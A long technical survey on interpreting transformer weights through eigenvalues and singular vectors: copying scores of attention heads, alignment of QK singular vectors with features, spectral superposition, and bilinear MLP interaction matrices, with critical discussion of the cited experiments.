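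Centring does not always correct a misleading score. The table with rows (3, 1) and (0, 0) raises the first token's logit whichever token the head attends to, so its output depends very little on its input, yet it scores 1 both before and after centring. Any table with a single non-zero eigenvalue must score 1 or −1, so a head with one dominant eigenvalue will get an extreme score whether or not it copies.

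Feng and Li (2026), in *Scaled Idempotence in Transformer Attention*, found a related property in six trained models with 2.8 to 235 billion parameters. In 4% to 8% of the heads, applying the OV matrix T twice came close to applying it once and rescaling the result, or T² ≈ αT. If this held exactly, every non-zero eigenvalue would equal α, because Tv = λv would imply λ² = αλ. The matrix's score would then be 1 or −1, depending on the sign of α. Feng and Li point out that a head can satisfy this relation without copying tokens.

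Their result is about the OV matrix without the embedding and unembedding. The token table has the eigenvalues of (OV)(EU), so the two scores are guaranteed to agree only if EU is a positive multiple of the identity. Papers that report "the eigenvalues of the OV circuit" do not always make clear which matrix they used.

### Predictions that came true

Given these problems, the best argument for the score is that it has led to correct predictions. One concerns induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. Such a head should have two positive scores, one for its OV table, because it copies, and one for the table that matches the current token with the token before each attended position. In Elhage and colleagues' two-layer model, every induction head scored near the maximum on both. They had chosen these heads for their strong connection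 to a previous-token head, which did not guarantee positive scores, because a strong connection can also have negative eigenvalues.

In another experiment, a researcher used scores to find inputs on which a model would fail. The researcher trained three attention-only transformers, namely a one-layer model, a two-layer model, and a one-layer model with "smeared" keys, which mix in the key from the previous position and so allow a single layer to do induction. The models had four heads per layer, a width of 32, and between 5,000 and 10,000 parameters. Each training sequence was a random block of six letters repeated four times.

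In all three models, the bigram table had a score very close to −1, so each letter lowered its own chance of coming next. This usually helps, because a letter repeats immediately only about once in 26 times. But it should hurt on blocks such as AABBCC, which are valid training sequences but very rare. On such blocks, the loss did rise, from 1.24 to 2.31 in the smeared model and from 1.40 to 2.31 in the two-layer model.

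The loss increased as predicted, but the cause is less certain. A head that finds its place by matching the current letter would also do poorly on AABBCC, because A is followed once by A and once by B. Removing the direct path and measuring the loss again would show how much of the increase comes from the negative score.

The researcher also predicted a difference between two models that did about equally well on ordinary sequences. After a string made of two different blocks, such as XYZRSTABCDEF, the two-layer model should start again from the first block, while the smeared model should repeat the second. The researcher based this prediction on attention patterns as well as the eigenvalues of the QK tables. The two-layer model clearly behaved as predicted, with a loss of 0.73 on the expected continuation and 6.42 on the other. The smeared model had only a mild preference, with losses of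 0.73 and 0.99.

The score suited this task unusually well because the models could solve it entirely by promoting or suppressing letters they had already seen, and because the imaginary parts of their eigenvalues were close to zero.

### What a negative score can mean

A negative OV score may mean that the head makes the tokens it attends to less likely. It may also mean that the head is clearing old information out of the residual stream so that later layers can reuse the space. Elhage and colleagues suggest this second explanation for some heads that have large negative eigenvalues in their OV matrix and attend mostly to the current position.

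A score alone can't confirm that a head suppresses tokens. *Copy Suppression* (2023) examined one head of GPT-2 small and checked its OV table column by column. For 84.7% of tokens, the token's effect on its own logit was among the ten most negative in its column. In real text, when the head attended strongly to an earlier token, that token was among the ten it suppressed most in 78% of the cases examined. The agreement between the two figures is reassuring because the second reflects which inputs actually occur, and the weights don't contain that information.

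*Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* (Bhargav and Gu, 2024) reports negative scores in a model that predicts numbers instead of words. The model has three layers and about 3.2 million parameters. Its input is a sequence of 40-dimensional vectors. Each vector after the first is the previous one multiplied by a number c, plus a fixed vector d. The model must predict the next vector without c or d as inputs, and its mean squared error was 0.0001.

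All eight heads in the last layer had OV matrices that resembled the negative of the identity matrix, and their eigenvalue scores were negative. Their QK matrices resembled the identity itself. An identity QK matrix makes the attention score a plain dot product, so each head attends to vectors similar to the current one and then subtracts them. Bhargav and Gu think that the first layer overshoots the answer and that these heads correct it.

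They tested the QK half of this account by replacing the QK matrix in five of the eight heads with a projection onto 64 random directions out of 128, which is the closest thing to an identity that a head of this size allows. The error stayed at 0.0001. This is better evidence than the resemblance alone, because it shows that the model doesn't need whatever else those matrices contain. The test would be stronger with a comparison that removed the five heads entirely, because if the error stayed the same then too, the result of the replacement would mean little.

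The first layer of the same model shows that heads can copy even when their summed OV matrices do not resemble the identity matrix. When Bhargav and Gu applied these matrices to vectors that occur in the residual stream, the outputs were roughly the inputs multiplied by 2.1 to 2.5 (R² = 0.83). The fit was worse on random vectors (R² = 0.60). The part of each output outside the space that the embedding uses had 84% of the output's length. Eigenvalues reflect all directions in the stream equally, including those that the data never reach, so they may not reveal copying that happens only in the directions the model uses.

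### Heads with mixed eigenvalues

Many heads score well away from both extremes, and these heads are much harder to interpret. Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, trained models small enough to examine such a head in detail. The task comes from sentences like "When John and Mary went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the next word should be the name that has appeared only once. Adhikari reduced each sentence to a start token, two different names, one of those names again, and a separator, after which the model must give the other name. With six names, there are 60 possible sequences. The vocabulary has eight tokens, the residual stream has eight dimensions, and the models have no MLPs or normalisation layers.

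A one-layer model with a single head failed because it attended equally to both names. Its OV table raised the logit of each name it attended to, so each name got a probability of about 50%. With two heads of half the size, the model reached 100% accuracy. Every training batch contained all 60 sequences, so this accuracy doesn't show how the model would handle new inputs, but it does mean the weights contain a complete solution.

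The first head's OV matrix has only positive eigenvalues and a score of 1. The head attends about equally to the first two names and raises the logits of both. The second head's OV matrix has a score of 0.55. Half of its eigenvalues are positive, and the other half are complex with negative real parts. Adhikari interprets this as a mixture of copying and inverted rotation that in effect lowers the logit of the wrong name.

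That interpretation relies heavily on a separate measurement. Adhikari compared each head's output at the separator with the embeddings of the two names. The first head's output was closest to the sum of the two embeddings, and the second's was closest to the right name's embedding minus the wrong one's. Adding the two outputs strengthens the right name and cancels the wrong one, although Adhikari notes that the division between the heads is not perfectly clean. This division can't be inferred from the score of 0.55, because a head that copied some names and scrambled others might have the same score. The eigenvalues also can't explain why the right name ends up stronger. Both names pass through the same OV matrix, so the head can favour one of them consistently only by attending to the two unequally.

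The QK matrices are even harder to interpret. The first head has an eigenvalue of about −5.2, but complex eigenvalues with positive real parts almost cancel it, giving a score of −0.06. The second has an eigenvalue of about −17.5 and a score of −0.65. Adhikari takes the negative eigenvalues to mean that the heads avoid attending to certain tokens or directions. It is doubtful that the first head avoids particular names, because it still attended to the same two positions when Adhikari replaced all six name embeddings with their average. It was mostly using position. Position also matters to the task, since a model trained without it reached only about 70% accuracy.

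Adhikari also trained a two-layer model with one head per layer, which solved the task in a different way. Removing the first layer's contribution to the second head's queries reduced accuracy by about 100%, and removing its contribution to the values reduced it by about 93%. This dependence involves the product of matrices from both heads, so it would not show up in the eigenvalues of either head alone.

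### What a copying head knows

A high copying score doesn't show what the head copies or why, and it is easy to get this wrong. One example comes from a transformer trained on Nietzsche's writings, one character at a time. It has six layers with four heads each. One head in the last layer had a copying score of 0.615, while the next highest of the 24 heads scored 0.35.

The researcher first looked at the head's eigenvectors, but they didn't help because each one mixed all the characters together, and characters with long embedding or unembedding vectors dominated the mix. The diagonal of the OV table was easier to use because the researcher could divide out those lengths for each character separately. Many characters clearly raised their own logits, which confirmed that the head copies. The quotation mark had the largest effect, 0.594.

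This suggested that the head might have learned that quotation marks come in pairs, in which case it should attend to a quotation mark that is still open. The researcher tested a few handwritten prompts and found that the head mostly attended to the character that had followed an earlier occurrence of the current one. Swapping the words in a prompt moved the attention accordingly. The head was an induction head, and quotation marks had no special role in its attention.

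The head had some of the effects needed to close brackets, but it didn't distinguish brackets that were still open from those already closed. Attending to an opening bracket raised the logit of a closing bracket by 0.556, and attending to a closing bracket lowered the logit of an opening one. However, the head favoured the most recent bracket, whether or not it was still open. In "A (B (C) D", it attended more to the second opening bracket, which has already been closed, than to the first, which hasn't.

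So the OV table contained half of a rule for closing brackets, and the attention scores never supplied the other half. Someone who read only the OV table would have wrongly concluded that the model uses a grammatical feature. The prompts were few and written by hand, and the researcher calls these tests suggestive. Even so, both failures were easy to find by running the model, while the claim that the head copies tokens held up.

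Copying heads also seldom yield features with names for a mathematical reason. If a head copied perfectly, its table would multiply every mix of tokens within its reach by the same number, so every such mix would be an eigenvector and none would stand out. When the eigenvalues are close but not equal, small changes to the weights can greatly change the directions of the eigenvectors. An eigenvector is more likely to correspond to something specific when its eigenvalue is far from the rest. That might happen in some heads that Elhage and colleagues saw in slightly larger models. Those heads copy a mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words instead of the words themselves. For most heads, the eigenvalues identify an operation, such as copying or suppression, but the features it acts on have to be found some other way.

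## When singular vectors coincide with features

One option is to apply the SVD to a head's QK matrix. A QK matrix can look for one property at the attending position and a different one at the attended position, and the SVD suits this because it gives each piece of the matrix two directions. Let r and s be the residual stream vectors at the attending and attended positions. If the QK matrix has singular values σₖ, left singular vectors uₖ and right singular vectors vₖ, the score before scaling is

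rᵀQᵀKs = Σₖ σₖ (uₖ · r)(vₖ · s).

Each term multiplies the component of r along uₖ by the component of s along vₖ. For example, in the induction head that completes "Mrs Potter", one term might match "this token is Mrs" in r with "the token before this was Mrs" in s.

Finding features this way assumes that a head attends to a position because the two stream vectors contain a particular pair of features. Training then supposedly gives each important pair its own term in the sum, with one feature along uₖ and its partner along vₖ. If so, an analyst can treat the singular vectors as candidate features, look for them in the model's activations, and test the effect of removing them.

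The claim about training needs the most support. For even one singular vector to line up with a feature is surprising. For several to line up, the features must also be nearly perpendicular, because singular vectors are always perpendicular to each other.

### Lists of tokens from GPT-2

In 2022, two researchers applied the SVD to the OV and MLP matrices of GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers and about 300 million parameters. They multiplied each singular vector by the unembedding and listed the tokens with the highest values. In one late head, successive vectors gave words about writing, recording, newspapers and social media. Another head had a vector with tokens for fire at one end and ice at the other. The researchers found that 70% to 80% of the top 50 vectors in the later layers were interpretable, but most in the earliest layers were not. Random matrices gave no recognisable groups of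 tokens.

A list of tokens only labels a direction, so the researchers also deleted individual singular vectors from the weights. This changed the logits of related tokens more than those of unrelated ones. But the model's predictions were surprisingly hard to change, perhaps because several layers do similar work.

The method never worked on QK matrices. One of the researchers suspected that attention often performs syntactic operations, which a list of tokens can't describe. If so, the singular vectors might still be features, but not ones that tokens can describe. For instance, an induction head's keys depend on what an earlier head wrote into the residual stream, and the unembedding doesn't translate that into a token. But the method would also fail if the singular vectors weren't features at all. Telling these explanations apart requires a model whose features are already known.

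### A head trained on known features

In *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026) built such a model by adding an attention head to Elhage and colleagues' toy model of superposition. Each token is a sum of feature directions, with each direction multiplied by its feature's strength. As in the original toy model, the model has to reconstruct the strengths from the token, but its head also has to reproduce a target attention pattern.

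The researchers choose the pattern by giving each pair of features a target value. To get the target score for two tokens, they multiply each pair's target value by the strengths of its two features, then add up the products. A softmax then turns the target scores into target attention weights. The model learns its feature directions and its QK matrix together, so the researchers can compare the two directly.

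They first trained a model without the head, using 20 features in 10 dimensions. The features formed ten pairs of opposite directions, one per dimension. Then they added a head that should attend when feature 0 is in the attending token and feature 1 is in the attended token. After training, the QK matrix had a single large singular value. The corresponding left singular vector lined up with feature 0 and the right singular vector with feature 1. Both features had also become perpendicular to the other 18, which now shared the remaining eight dimensions.

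To see intuitively why the alignment occurs, call the two features w₀ and w₁. The score w₀ᵀQᵀKw₁ should be large, which pulls the vector QᵀKw₁ towards w₀. The other features should score low with w₁, so they don't pull the vector towards them. By the same reasoning, KᵀQw₀ moves towards w₁. Multiplying w₁ by QᵀK and then by its transpose therefore gives roughly a multiple of w₁, which is the defining property of a right singular vector.

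The larger run had 100 features in 50 dimensions. Its head had to respond to 20 separate pairs of features, with target values falling in equal steps from 26 to 7. All 40 of these features lined up with singular vectors, and the singular values reflected the targets.

The result held when Franco and colleagues varied the relative weight of the two losses by a factor of 100, the number of features from 10 to 30, and the head's width from 4 to 10. It also held in a version with rotary embedding, where they decomposed the QK matrix for distance zero. It failed when each feature appeared in fewer than about 4% of tokens, because the relevant pairs then occurred too rarely for the head to learn them.

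### What the theorems assume

Franco and colleagues also prove that alignment should occur when the features are fixed, only the QK matrix is trained, and a single pair (x₁, y₁) matters. Let the columns of X be the features that can appear in the attending token, and the columns of Y those that can appear in the attended token. The loss then has a unique minimum at

QᵀK = α (XXᵀ)⁻¹x₁ y₁ᵀ(YYᵀ)⁻¹,

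where α is a positive number. This matrix has one singular piece, whose vectors point along (XXᵀ)⁻¹x₁ and (YYᵀ)⁻¹y₁. The inverses correct for how the features are spread over the space. If they are spread evenly in all directions, XXᵀ and YYᵀ are multiples of the identity, and the singular vectors match the two features exactly.

This is less surprising than it looks, because the target attention in the proof comes from a matrix that already has this form. The proof shows that no other matrix can achieve the same loss. The target is reasonable. If the other features span the whole space, no matrix can give the pair (x₁, y₁) a score of 1 and every other pair a score of 0, and the target matrix is the least-squares approximation to that rule. But a head in a language model learns from next-token prediction, and nothing guarantees that this training favours a target of the same form.

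Another theorem allows the features to be spread slightly unevenly. The unevenness is the largest absolute eigenvalue of (D/N)XXᵀ − I, where N is the number of features and D the number of dimensions, and it is zero when the spread is perfectly even. The theorem limits the angle between feature and singular vector, but if both sets of features are equally uneven, the limit is informative only when the unevenness is below about 0.11. Franco and colleagues estimated the unevenness for GPT-2 small, using sparse autoencoder directions as a stand-in for its features, and got 10 to 55 depending on the layer, so the theorem offers no guarantee for that model.

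They used the toy model to test whether alignment still holds where the proof doesn't apply. They froze the features, stretched them along a random direction to match the range in GPT-2, and trained only the head. The average cosine between the features and their closest singular vectors stayed above 0.75. They call this good alignment, but a cosine of 0.75 is an angle of about 41°. A random direction in ten dimensions would score about 0.6, because the measure takes the best match among ten perpendicular vectors. Multiplying the singular vectors by XXᵀ improved the match considerably, but an analyst who doesn't know the features can't compute XXᵀ.

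### The order of alignment

Franco and colleagues followed one model with 20 features, 10 dimensions and four relevant pairs through 10,000 training steps. The pairs aligned one after another, starting with the one that had the highest target. That pair's query feature hardly moved during training. The leading left singular vector turned towards it and aligned with it at about step 1,500. The next singular vector kept shifting until about step 4,000. Then the next pair's query feature abruptly moved too, towards a position perpendicular to the first pair's query feature. The remaining pairs followed the same pattern.

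So the features also move toward the singular vectors. Franco and colleagues attribute this to the reconstruction loss, since overlapping features are harder to tell apart. They prove a version of this for two pairs, one already aligned and the other free to move. The training objective in the proof explicitly penalizes overlap, and the best solution removes the overlap if this can be done without harming attention. Features in the toy model also occur independently of each other, so there is little reason to keep any two close together. Related features in a language model often occur together, and they may not separate in the same way.

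The toy model reconstructs its features with the transpose of the matrix that writes them, so skewing the feature directions would change its output. If Turner and colleagues' transformer has no normalisation layers, the angles between its features can change without affecting the output, while the singular vectors of each QK matrix always stay perpendicular. The output of such a model therefore doesn't determine whether its features align with the singular vectors. Alignment would have to come from training that favours versions of the model in which the features used by a head are perpendicular.

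### Heads with too many features

A head of width 5 has at most five non-zero singular values, so it can't give each of six pairs its own term. Franco and colleagues trained heads of this width on five to ten pairs, and heads of width 10 on ten to twenty. When the pairs outnumbered the singular vectors, the pairs with the highest targets each had their own singular vector, and the pairs with the lowest targets mostly shared the one with the smallest singular value.

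The head can't distinguish the pairs that share a vector. If one pair is (x₅, y₅) and another is (x₆, y₆), the shared term is also large when x₅ is paired with y₆. This resembles the "keep … in bay" error.

Franco and colleagues describe this experiment as preliminary, but it may be the closest to a small language model. Each head in Turner and colleagues' model has a width of 64 but handles a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens, so it could easily have more than 64 useful pairs. If the toy result carries over, the leading singular vectors would still be good candidates, and the last few would be mixtures.

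### Sparse attention decomposition

Nobody has a list of a trained language model's true features to compare with the singular vectors, so Franco and colleagues test a consequence of alignment. If each relevant pair has its own term in the score and only a few of those pairs are present, only a few terms should be large, which they call sparse attention decomposition.

Since a softmax depends only on differences between scores, they subtract the average score of the other positions from the score of the attended one. They then split this difference, called relative attention, into its singular terms. To measure sparsity, they square the mean absolute value of the terms and divide by their mean square. The result is 1 if all n terms are the same size and 1/n if only one is non-zero.

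In the toy model, the terms behaved as predicted. When one relevant pair was present, the trained head produced one large term, which grew with the strength of the features. The terms were somewhat less sparse when two pairs were present and much less sparse when none were.

Franco and colleagues also studied a real model, Pythia-160M, which has 130 evenly spaced checkpoints. They ran a single prompt from the task that Adhikari simplified, in which the model should give the name mentioned only once. They examined 12 heads that earlier work had linked to this task, each at the token pairs where it performs its role in the task. The terms became sparser over training, much as in the toy model. By the end, one to four singular vectors typically accounted for a head's relative attention. Some heads showed little sparsity, possibly because they respond to more features. They tested GPT-2 only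 after training, but on 128 prompts, and a small number of vectors was again enough for most heads.

These counts can be too low because some terms are negative. Franco and colleagues count the fewest terms whose sum reaches the total. Suppose a head has four terms, 5, 4, −4 and −3, which add up to 2. The first term alone exceeds the total, so the count is one, although all four are about equally large. The sparsity measure is better evidence because it avoids this problem. It gives 0.97 here, almost the maximum, because the terms are similar in size.

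### The rotated control and the small singular values

Franco and colleagues tested whether a head might have sparse terms simply because a few of its singular values are much larger than the rest. They randomly rotated the singular vectors of each Pythia head and kept the singular values unchanged. The rotated vectors showed no growth in sparsity during training, so the sparsity must depend on the directions of the singular vectors.

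The rotated vectors no longer multiply out to the head's own QK matrix, so the control compares the trained matrix with an unrelated one that has the same spectrum. This shows that the trained matrix suits the activations, but not that the SVD is the best way to split it. The same matrix can be written as a sum of simple terms in many other ways, and one of them might give terms that are just as sparse or that match the features better.

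The largest terms in Pythia often had some of the smallest singular values. This is possible because each term also depends on the activations. For example, a singular value of 5 with activation components of 1 and 0.5 contributes 2.5 to the score, while a singular value of 0.2 with components of 10 and 8 contributes 16. A spectral model that kept only the larger singular value would lose 16 of a total score of 18.5.

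This pattern strengthens the argument from the control, because a few dominant singular values could not have produced it. But it is also strong evidence against truncating QK matrices by singular value. It differs from the pattern in the toy model, where the largest singular values belonged to the most important pairs. The toy model's features all have strengths in the same range, while in a language model some directions may carry much larger activations than others, and a head can use those directions with only a small weight.

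Alignment predicts sparse terms, but other arrangements can also produce them, so sparsity is indirect evidence even with the control. Franco and colleagues say they did not directly examine features in real models. They cite earlier studies, including two by Franco and Crovella, as evidence that singular vectors in those models are interpretable or causally relevant. They also acknowledge that some singular vectors may follow directions overrepresented among a model's features, rather than individual features.

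### Two features that overlap

The problem with overlapping features is easiest to see in two dimensions. Let the features be a = (1, 0) and b = (½, √3/2), which are 60° apart, and suppose a head should attend when the same feature is present in both tokens. The simplest QK matrix for this is aaᵀ + bbᵀ, which has rows (1.25, 0.43) and (0.43, 0.75). This matrix is symmetric with positive eigenvalues, so its eigenvectors are also its singular vectors.

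The eigenvalues are 1.5 and 0.5. The eigenvector for 1.5 is (√3/2, ½), which lies halfway between the features, 30° from each. The eigenvector for 0.5 is perpendicular to it and points along the difference between the features. Neither eigenvector is a feature, but in a model with many dimensions, an analyst who saw only these two vectors would have no reason to suspect that.

The SVD fails to find the features even when a head distinguishes matches from mismatches perfectly. The head above barely distinguishes them, scoring 1.25 when a is paired with a and 1 when a is paired with b. A matrix with rows (1, −0.58) and (−0.58, 1.67) scores exactly 1 for a match and 0 for a mismatch, but its singular vectors are the same two directions as before. Only the singular values change, to 2 for the contrast and ⅔ for the halfway direction.

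Sparsity does not help here either. If both tokens contain only a, the score of 1 splits into two equal terms of 0.5. If both tokens contain a and b at full strength, the stream vectors lie along the halfway direction, and the whole score of 2 comes from one term. Counting the large terms would therefore give the wrong number of features in both cases.

In Franco and colleagues' toy model, training removes this problem by moving the features apart. The example therefore shows what happens when training leaves two features close together, for instance because keeping them close helps the model.

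### Two features of equal strength

Perpendicular features can also be hard to find. If b is (0, 1) instead, aaᵀ + bbᵀ is the identity matrix, whose singular values are both 1. As with the triangle of features, any two perpendicular directions in the plane can then serve as the singular vectors. The pair that software returns depends on the algorithm and rounding errors rather than on the features. For a head that pairs different features, the same ambiguity affects both the left and right singular vectors, because rotating them together leaves the matrix unchanged.

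Trained weights are unlikely to have exactly equal singular values, but nearly equal ones make the singular vectors as unstable as the eigenvectors of a copying head. Suppose the features are the singular vectors of a 2×2 matrix, with singular values 1.01 and 0.99. Adding 0.01 to each of the two off-diagonal entries turns the singular vectors by 22.5°. If the singular values were 1.5 and 0.5, the same change would turn them by only about 0.6°.

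In every experiment with several pairs, Franco and colleagues gave each pair a different target, so they never tested a tie. Language models may well contain features that matter about equally, such as those for two types of bracket.

Readers of the 2022 work on GPT-2 raised the same objection to its lists of tokens. One of the researchers replied that a head's 64 singular values were reasonably well spaced, falling roughly exponentially to about 0.6. If they start near 10, neighbouring values differ by about 4%, and a disturbance of around 2% could, depending on where it falls, turn a pair of vectors by 22.5°.

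The readable lists are better evidence that a head deals with a particular subject than that any one of its singular vectors is a feature. In many heads, the successive vectors covered aspects of one broad subject, such as writing, recording and newspapers. A random mixture of those vectors would probably still give a list of words about the media.

### Eigenspaces and the geometry between features

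If a tie leaves the individual vectors undetermined, analysts can study the subspace they span instead. In the example with two perpendicular features, the plane that the features span is still well defined. *Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) argues that analysts should study such subspaces and how features are arranged inside them.

Features can share dimensions for different reasons. Marine biology and abstract algebra might overlap only because they rarely appear in the same text, so storing them together causes little interference. The days of the week might share a plane because their order matters and a circle represents it well. Describing the days as a list of separate directions would leave out their circular arrangement.

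Their main tool is the matrix F = WWᵀ, where the columns of W are the feature directions. In their example, "rock", "paper" and "scissors" form an equilateral triangle in a plane, and "heads" and "tails" point in opposite directions along an axis perpendicular to it. F has an eigenvalue of 1.5 for every direction in the plane and 2 for the axis. An eigenspace is the set of all directions with the same eigenvalue, so the plane is the eigenspace for one game and the axis is the eigenspace for the other. F doesn't depend on the order in which the features are listed, unlike a table of the angles between them.

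For each feature, Ivanov and colleagues calculate the fraction of its squared length that lies in each eigenspace. "Rock" lies entirely in the plane. Ivanov and colleagues also prove that every feature lies in a single eigenspace if the model uses its full capacity. A model does this when its features' shares of a dimension, as Elhage and colleagues defined them, add up to the number of dimensions.

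The proof uses an upper limit on each feature's share. The share is the feature's squared length divided by the average eigenvalue, weighted by the fraction of the feature in each eigenspace. It is at most the squared length times the same weighted average of 1/eigenvalue, and these limits always add up to the number of dimensions. If the shares also add up to that number, every feature must be at its limit. The reciprocal of an average equals the average of the reciprocals only when all the numbers are the same, so each feature must lie in a single eigenspace. The features then fall into mutually perpendicular groups, each spread evenly over its own subspace, as the triangle is over its plane.

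Ivanov and colleagues checked the condition in 3,200 training runs of the toy model without an attention head. Each run had 1,024 features and between 16 and 512 dimensions. In every run, the shares added up to almost the number of dimensions. The sum fell furthest short when features were very rare, and a few features then spread over many eigenspaces. These exceptions matter because researchers usually assume that the features of language are rare.

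This approach handles ties well but not the 60° pair. Each of those features has a share of 1/(1 + ¼), or 0.8, so together they use only 1.6 of the two dimensions, and the condition fails. The conclusion fails too, because each feature has three quarters of its squared length in one eigenspace and one quarter in the other. The calculation shows that the features are spread across eigenspaces, but it requires already knowing the features.

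The same difficulty affects most uses on real transformers. In the toy model, the columns of W are features by construction, but the columns of an embedding matrix correspond to tokens and those of an MLP's output matrix to neurons, so F would describe how tokens or neurons share space. Ivanov and colleagues acknowledge that they have verified full use of capacity only in toy models, and that nobody has directly measured whether each feature in a real model lies in a single eigenspace. They also attribute some of their clean results to the toy model being an autoencoder, whose gradients depend only on the dot products between features.

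The eigenvalues of trained weights are almost never exactly equal. If the 256 eigenvalues for the embedding of Turner and colleagues' model all differ, each eigenspace is a single line, and the theorem would hold exactly only if each of the 4,096 token vectors lay along one of 256 perpendicular lines. A useful analysis would have to treat nearby eigenvalues as equal, and the groups it found would depend on where the analyst drew the boundaries.

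## Eigenvectors of MLP weights

An analyst cannot simply multiply together the two matrices of an ordinary MLP, because the ReLU makes the effect of each weight depend on what else is active. Turner and colleagues' one-layer model has 1,024 neurons that switch on and off, which gives far too many combinations to treat separately.

One solution is to train a bilinear MLP, which applies two matrices to the same input and multiplies the results element by element. Many large language models already use gated MLPs, which do the same but pass one of the results through a nonlinear function before multiplying. Lee Sharkey suggested in 2023 that leaving out this function would make the layer easier to interpret. Michael Pearce, Thomas Dooms and Alice Rigg tested the idea in *Weight-based Decomposition* and then, with Sharkey and José Oramas, in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*.

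### From a product to eigenvectors

Let W and V be the layer's two input matrices and P its output matrix. Hidden unit i multiplies two dot products, (wᵢ · x)(vᵢ · x), where wᵢ and vᵢ are the i-th rows of W and V. To find how strongly the layer writes along some output direction u, let cᵢ be the i-th entry of Pᵀu and add up the units:

u · output = Σᵢ cᵢ (wᵢ · x)(vᵢ · x) = xᵀBx, where B = Σᵢ cᵢ wᵢvᵢᵀ.

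B need not be symmetric. But its entry for inputs 1 and 2 and its entry for inputs 2 and 1 both multiply the same product, x₁x₂, so only their sum matters. Replacing each with their average gives the symmetric matrix S = ½(B + Bᵀ), which Pearce and colleagues call an interaction matrix. Its eigenvalues λₖ are real and its eigenvectors dₖ are perpendicular, so

u · output = Σₖ λₖ (dₖ · x)².

A QK matrix needs two directions per term because it compares two different positions. Here x is on both sides, so one direction is enough.

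For example, take a layer with two inputs and one hidden unit, with w = (1, 0) and v = (0, 1). Its output is x₁x₂. B has rows (0, 1) and (0, 0), and S has rows (0, ½) and (½, 0). The eigenvectors of S are (1, 1)/√2, with eigenvalue ½, and (1, −1)/√2, with eigenvalue −½. The formula gives ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)², which equals x₁x₂. If only one input is active, at strength 1, the two terms are ¼ and −¼ and cancel. If both are active at strength 1, the terms are 1 and 0, so the output is 1. The layer acts as an AND gate on the two inputs, but its eigenvectors are their sum and difference.

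Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026) explain in *When Are Two Networks the Same?* that two bilinear layers compute the same function exactly when their symmetric interaction matrices agree for every output, however much their W and V differ.

### Digits and clothes

The image classifiers have an embedding, one bilinear layer, and a final matrix that computes a score for each class. Each row of the final matrix is the output direction u for one class, so the decomposition needs no images. Multiplying an eigenvector by the embedding weights turns it into a picture.

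Many of these pictures are easy to recognise. For the digit 5, the eigenvectors with the two largest positive eigenvalues detect the horizontal top stroke at different positions, and the next two detect the bottom part. One eigenvector with a negative eigenvalue responds to an upward curve at the top right, which suggests that the digit is not a 5. In clothing classifiers, the eigenvectors mostly detect edges, such as the gap between trouser legs.

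Only a few eigenvectors matter. When Pearce and colleagues kept just ten per digit in a classifier of width 300, accuracy dropped by less than 1%, and the drop shrank roughly exponentially as they kept more. The later paper reports an even smaller drop. But handwritten digits are an easy test, since even linear models classify them well.

The leading eigenvectors are also similar across training runs, with cosine similarities of 0.8 to 0.9 between models of the same size. Comparing them is simpler than McCann's comparison of residual streams because the pixels are the same in every model, so no rotation is needed.

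Pearce and colleagues also tested the method on a rule that was known in advance. It came from an interpretability challenge that had asked people to work out the rule behind a classifier, which answers "true" if an image resembles either a particular picture of a 1 or its photographic negative. They trained a bilinear classifier on the same rule and decomposed the difference between its "true" and "false" outputs. They found one large eigenvalue, whose eigenvector showed the target picture and was sufficient for the task. The method clearly succeeded, but the rule suits it very well, because a squared dot product is large for both a pattern and its negative. The method doesn't work on the challenge's original network, which was not bilinear.

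### Noise, weight decay and legibility

Regularisation during training can make the eigenvectors easier to read. In *Weight-based Decomposition*, the eigenvectors of a model trained without it contained speckles and large values near the edges of the image, where pixels are rarely active. Adding random noise to every layer's input removed the large edge values and raised accuracy from 98.05% to 98.34%. Weight decay, which shrinks weights during training, smoothed the fine speckles but lowered accuracy. A model trained with both had much cleaner eigenvectors and matched the unregularised model's accuracy.

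Other common techniques helped less. Dropout, which disables random units during training, had little effect on the eigenvectors. Shifting, rotating or blurring the training images changed the shapes of the patterns but did not stop the model from overfitting to the edges.

Noise and weight decay also affect the number of important eigenvectors. Pearce and colleagues estimate this number by squaring the sum of the absolute eigenvalues and dividing by the sum of their squares, which gives 1 for a single non-zero eigenvalue and n for n equal ones. They write in the main text that noise reduces the rank of the spectrum, but the measurements in their appendix show that noise increases the number of important eigenvectors and weight decay reduces it. The measurements are more reliable than the statement in the main text, so noise seems to make each eigenvector cleaner without reducing the number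 of important ones.

These results make it harder to draw conclusions from an uninterpretable spectrum. Many sets of weights have the same accuracy, so if the eigenvectors show only speckles, the training recipe may be the cause.

### Attacks built from the weights

If the eigenvectors matter to the classifier, an attacker should be able to exploit them. Pearce and colleagues designed faint patterns that, when added to an image of another digit, make a classifier mistake it for a 3. They took ten leading eigenvectors and used the pseudoinverse, a generalised matrix inverse, to find a pattern that activates only one of them. The eigenvector itself would be a poor choice of pattern because it overlaps with the eigenvectors of other digits.

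The resulting pattern doesn't look like a 3, but it lowered accuracy much more than the same pattern with its pixels shuffled, and the model misclassified many images as a 3. This is causal evidence that the classifier uses these directions, and constructing the pattern didn't require training or running the model. Another attack used only pixels near the edge, where an unregularised model had overfitted. This attack did use data, to select pixels active in fewer than 1% of images.

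### Small language models

The closest of these experiments to a very small transformer uses a one-layer model trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. The model has a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens, no normalisation layers and 22 million parameters, more than most one-layer models. The unembedding gives an output direction for every token, and an analyst can express each interaction matrix in terms of pairs of input tokens.

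A bilinear MLP can help the model avoid errors like "keep … in bay", which a single attention head can't avoid. Its interaction matrix for "mind" can have a large entry for "keep" and "in" and a small one for "keep" and "at". Pearce and colleagues used only the weights and the vocabulary to look for large entries in the TinyStories model with the quotation mark as output. For one head, 99 of the 100 largest entries paired a verb of speech, such as "say" or "whisper", with a comma or colon.

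The eigenvectors were harder to name. For the output "swim", they mostly reflected grammar that suits any verb, so the researchers subtracted the average direction of nine other verbs. One eigenvector then responded to aquatic animals as subjects. Another lowered the score of "swim" when the text mentioned water that people don't usually swim in, such as rain or puddles. The researchers derived these directions from the weights but named them by looking at the texts that activated them most.

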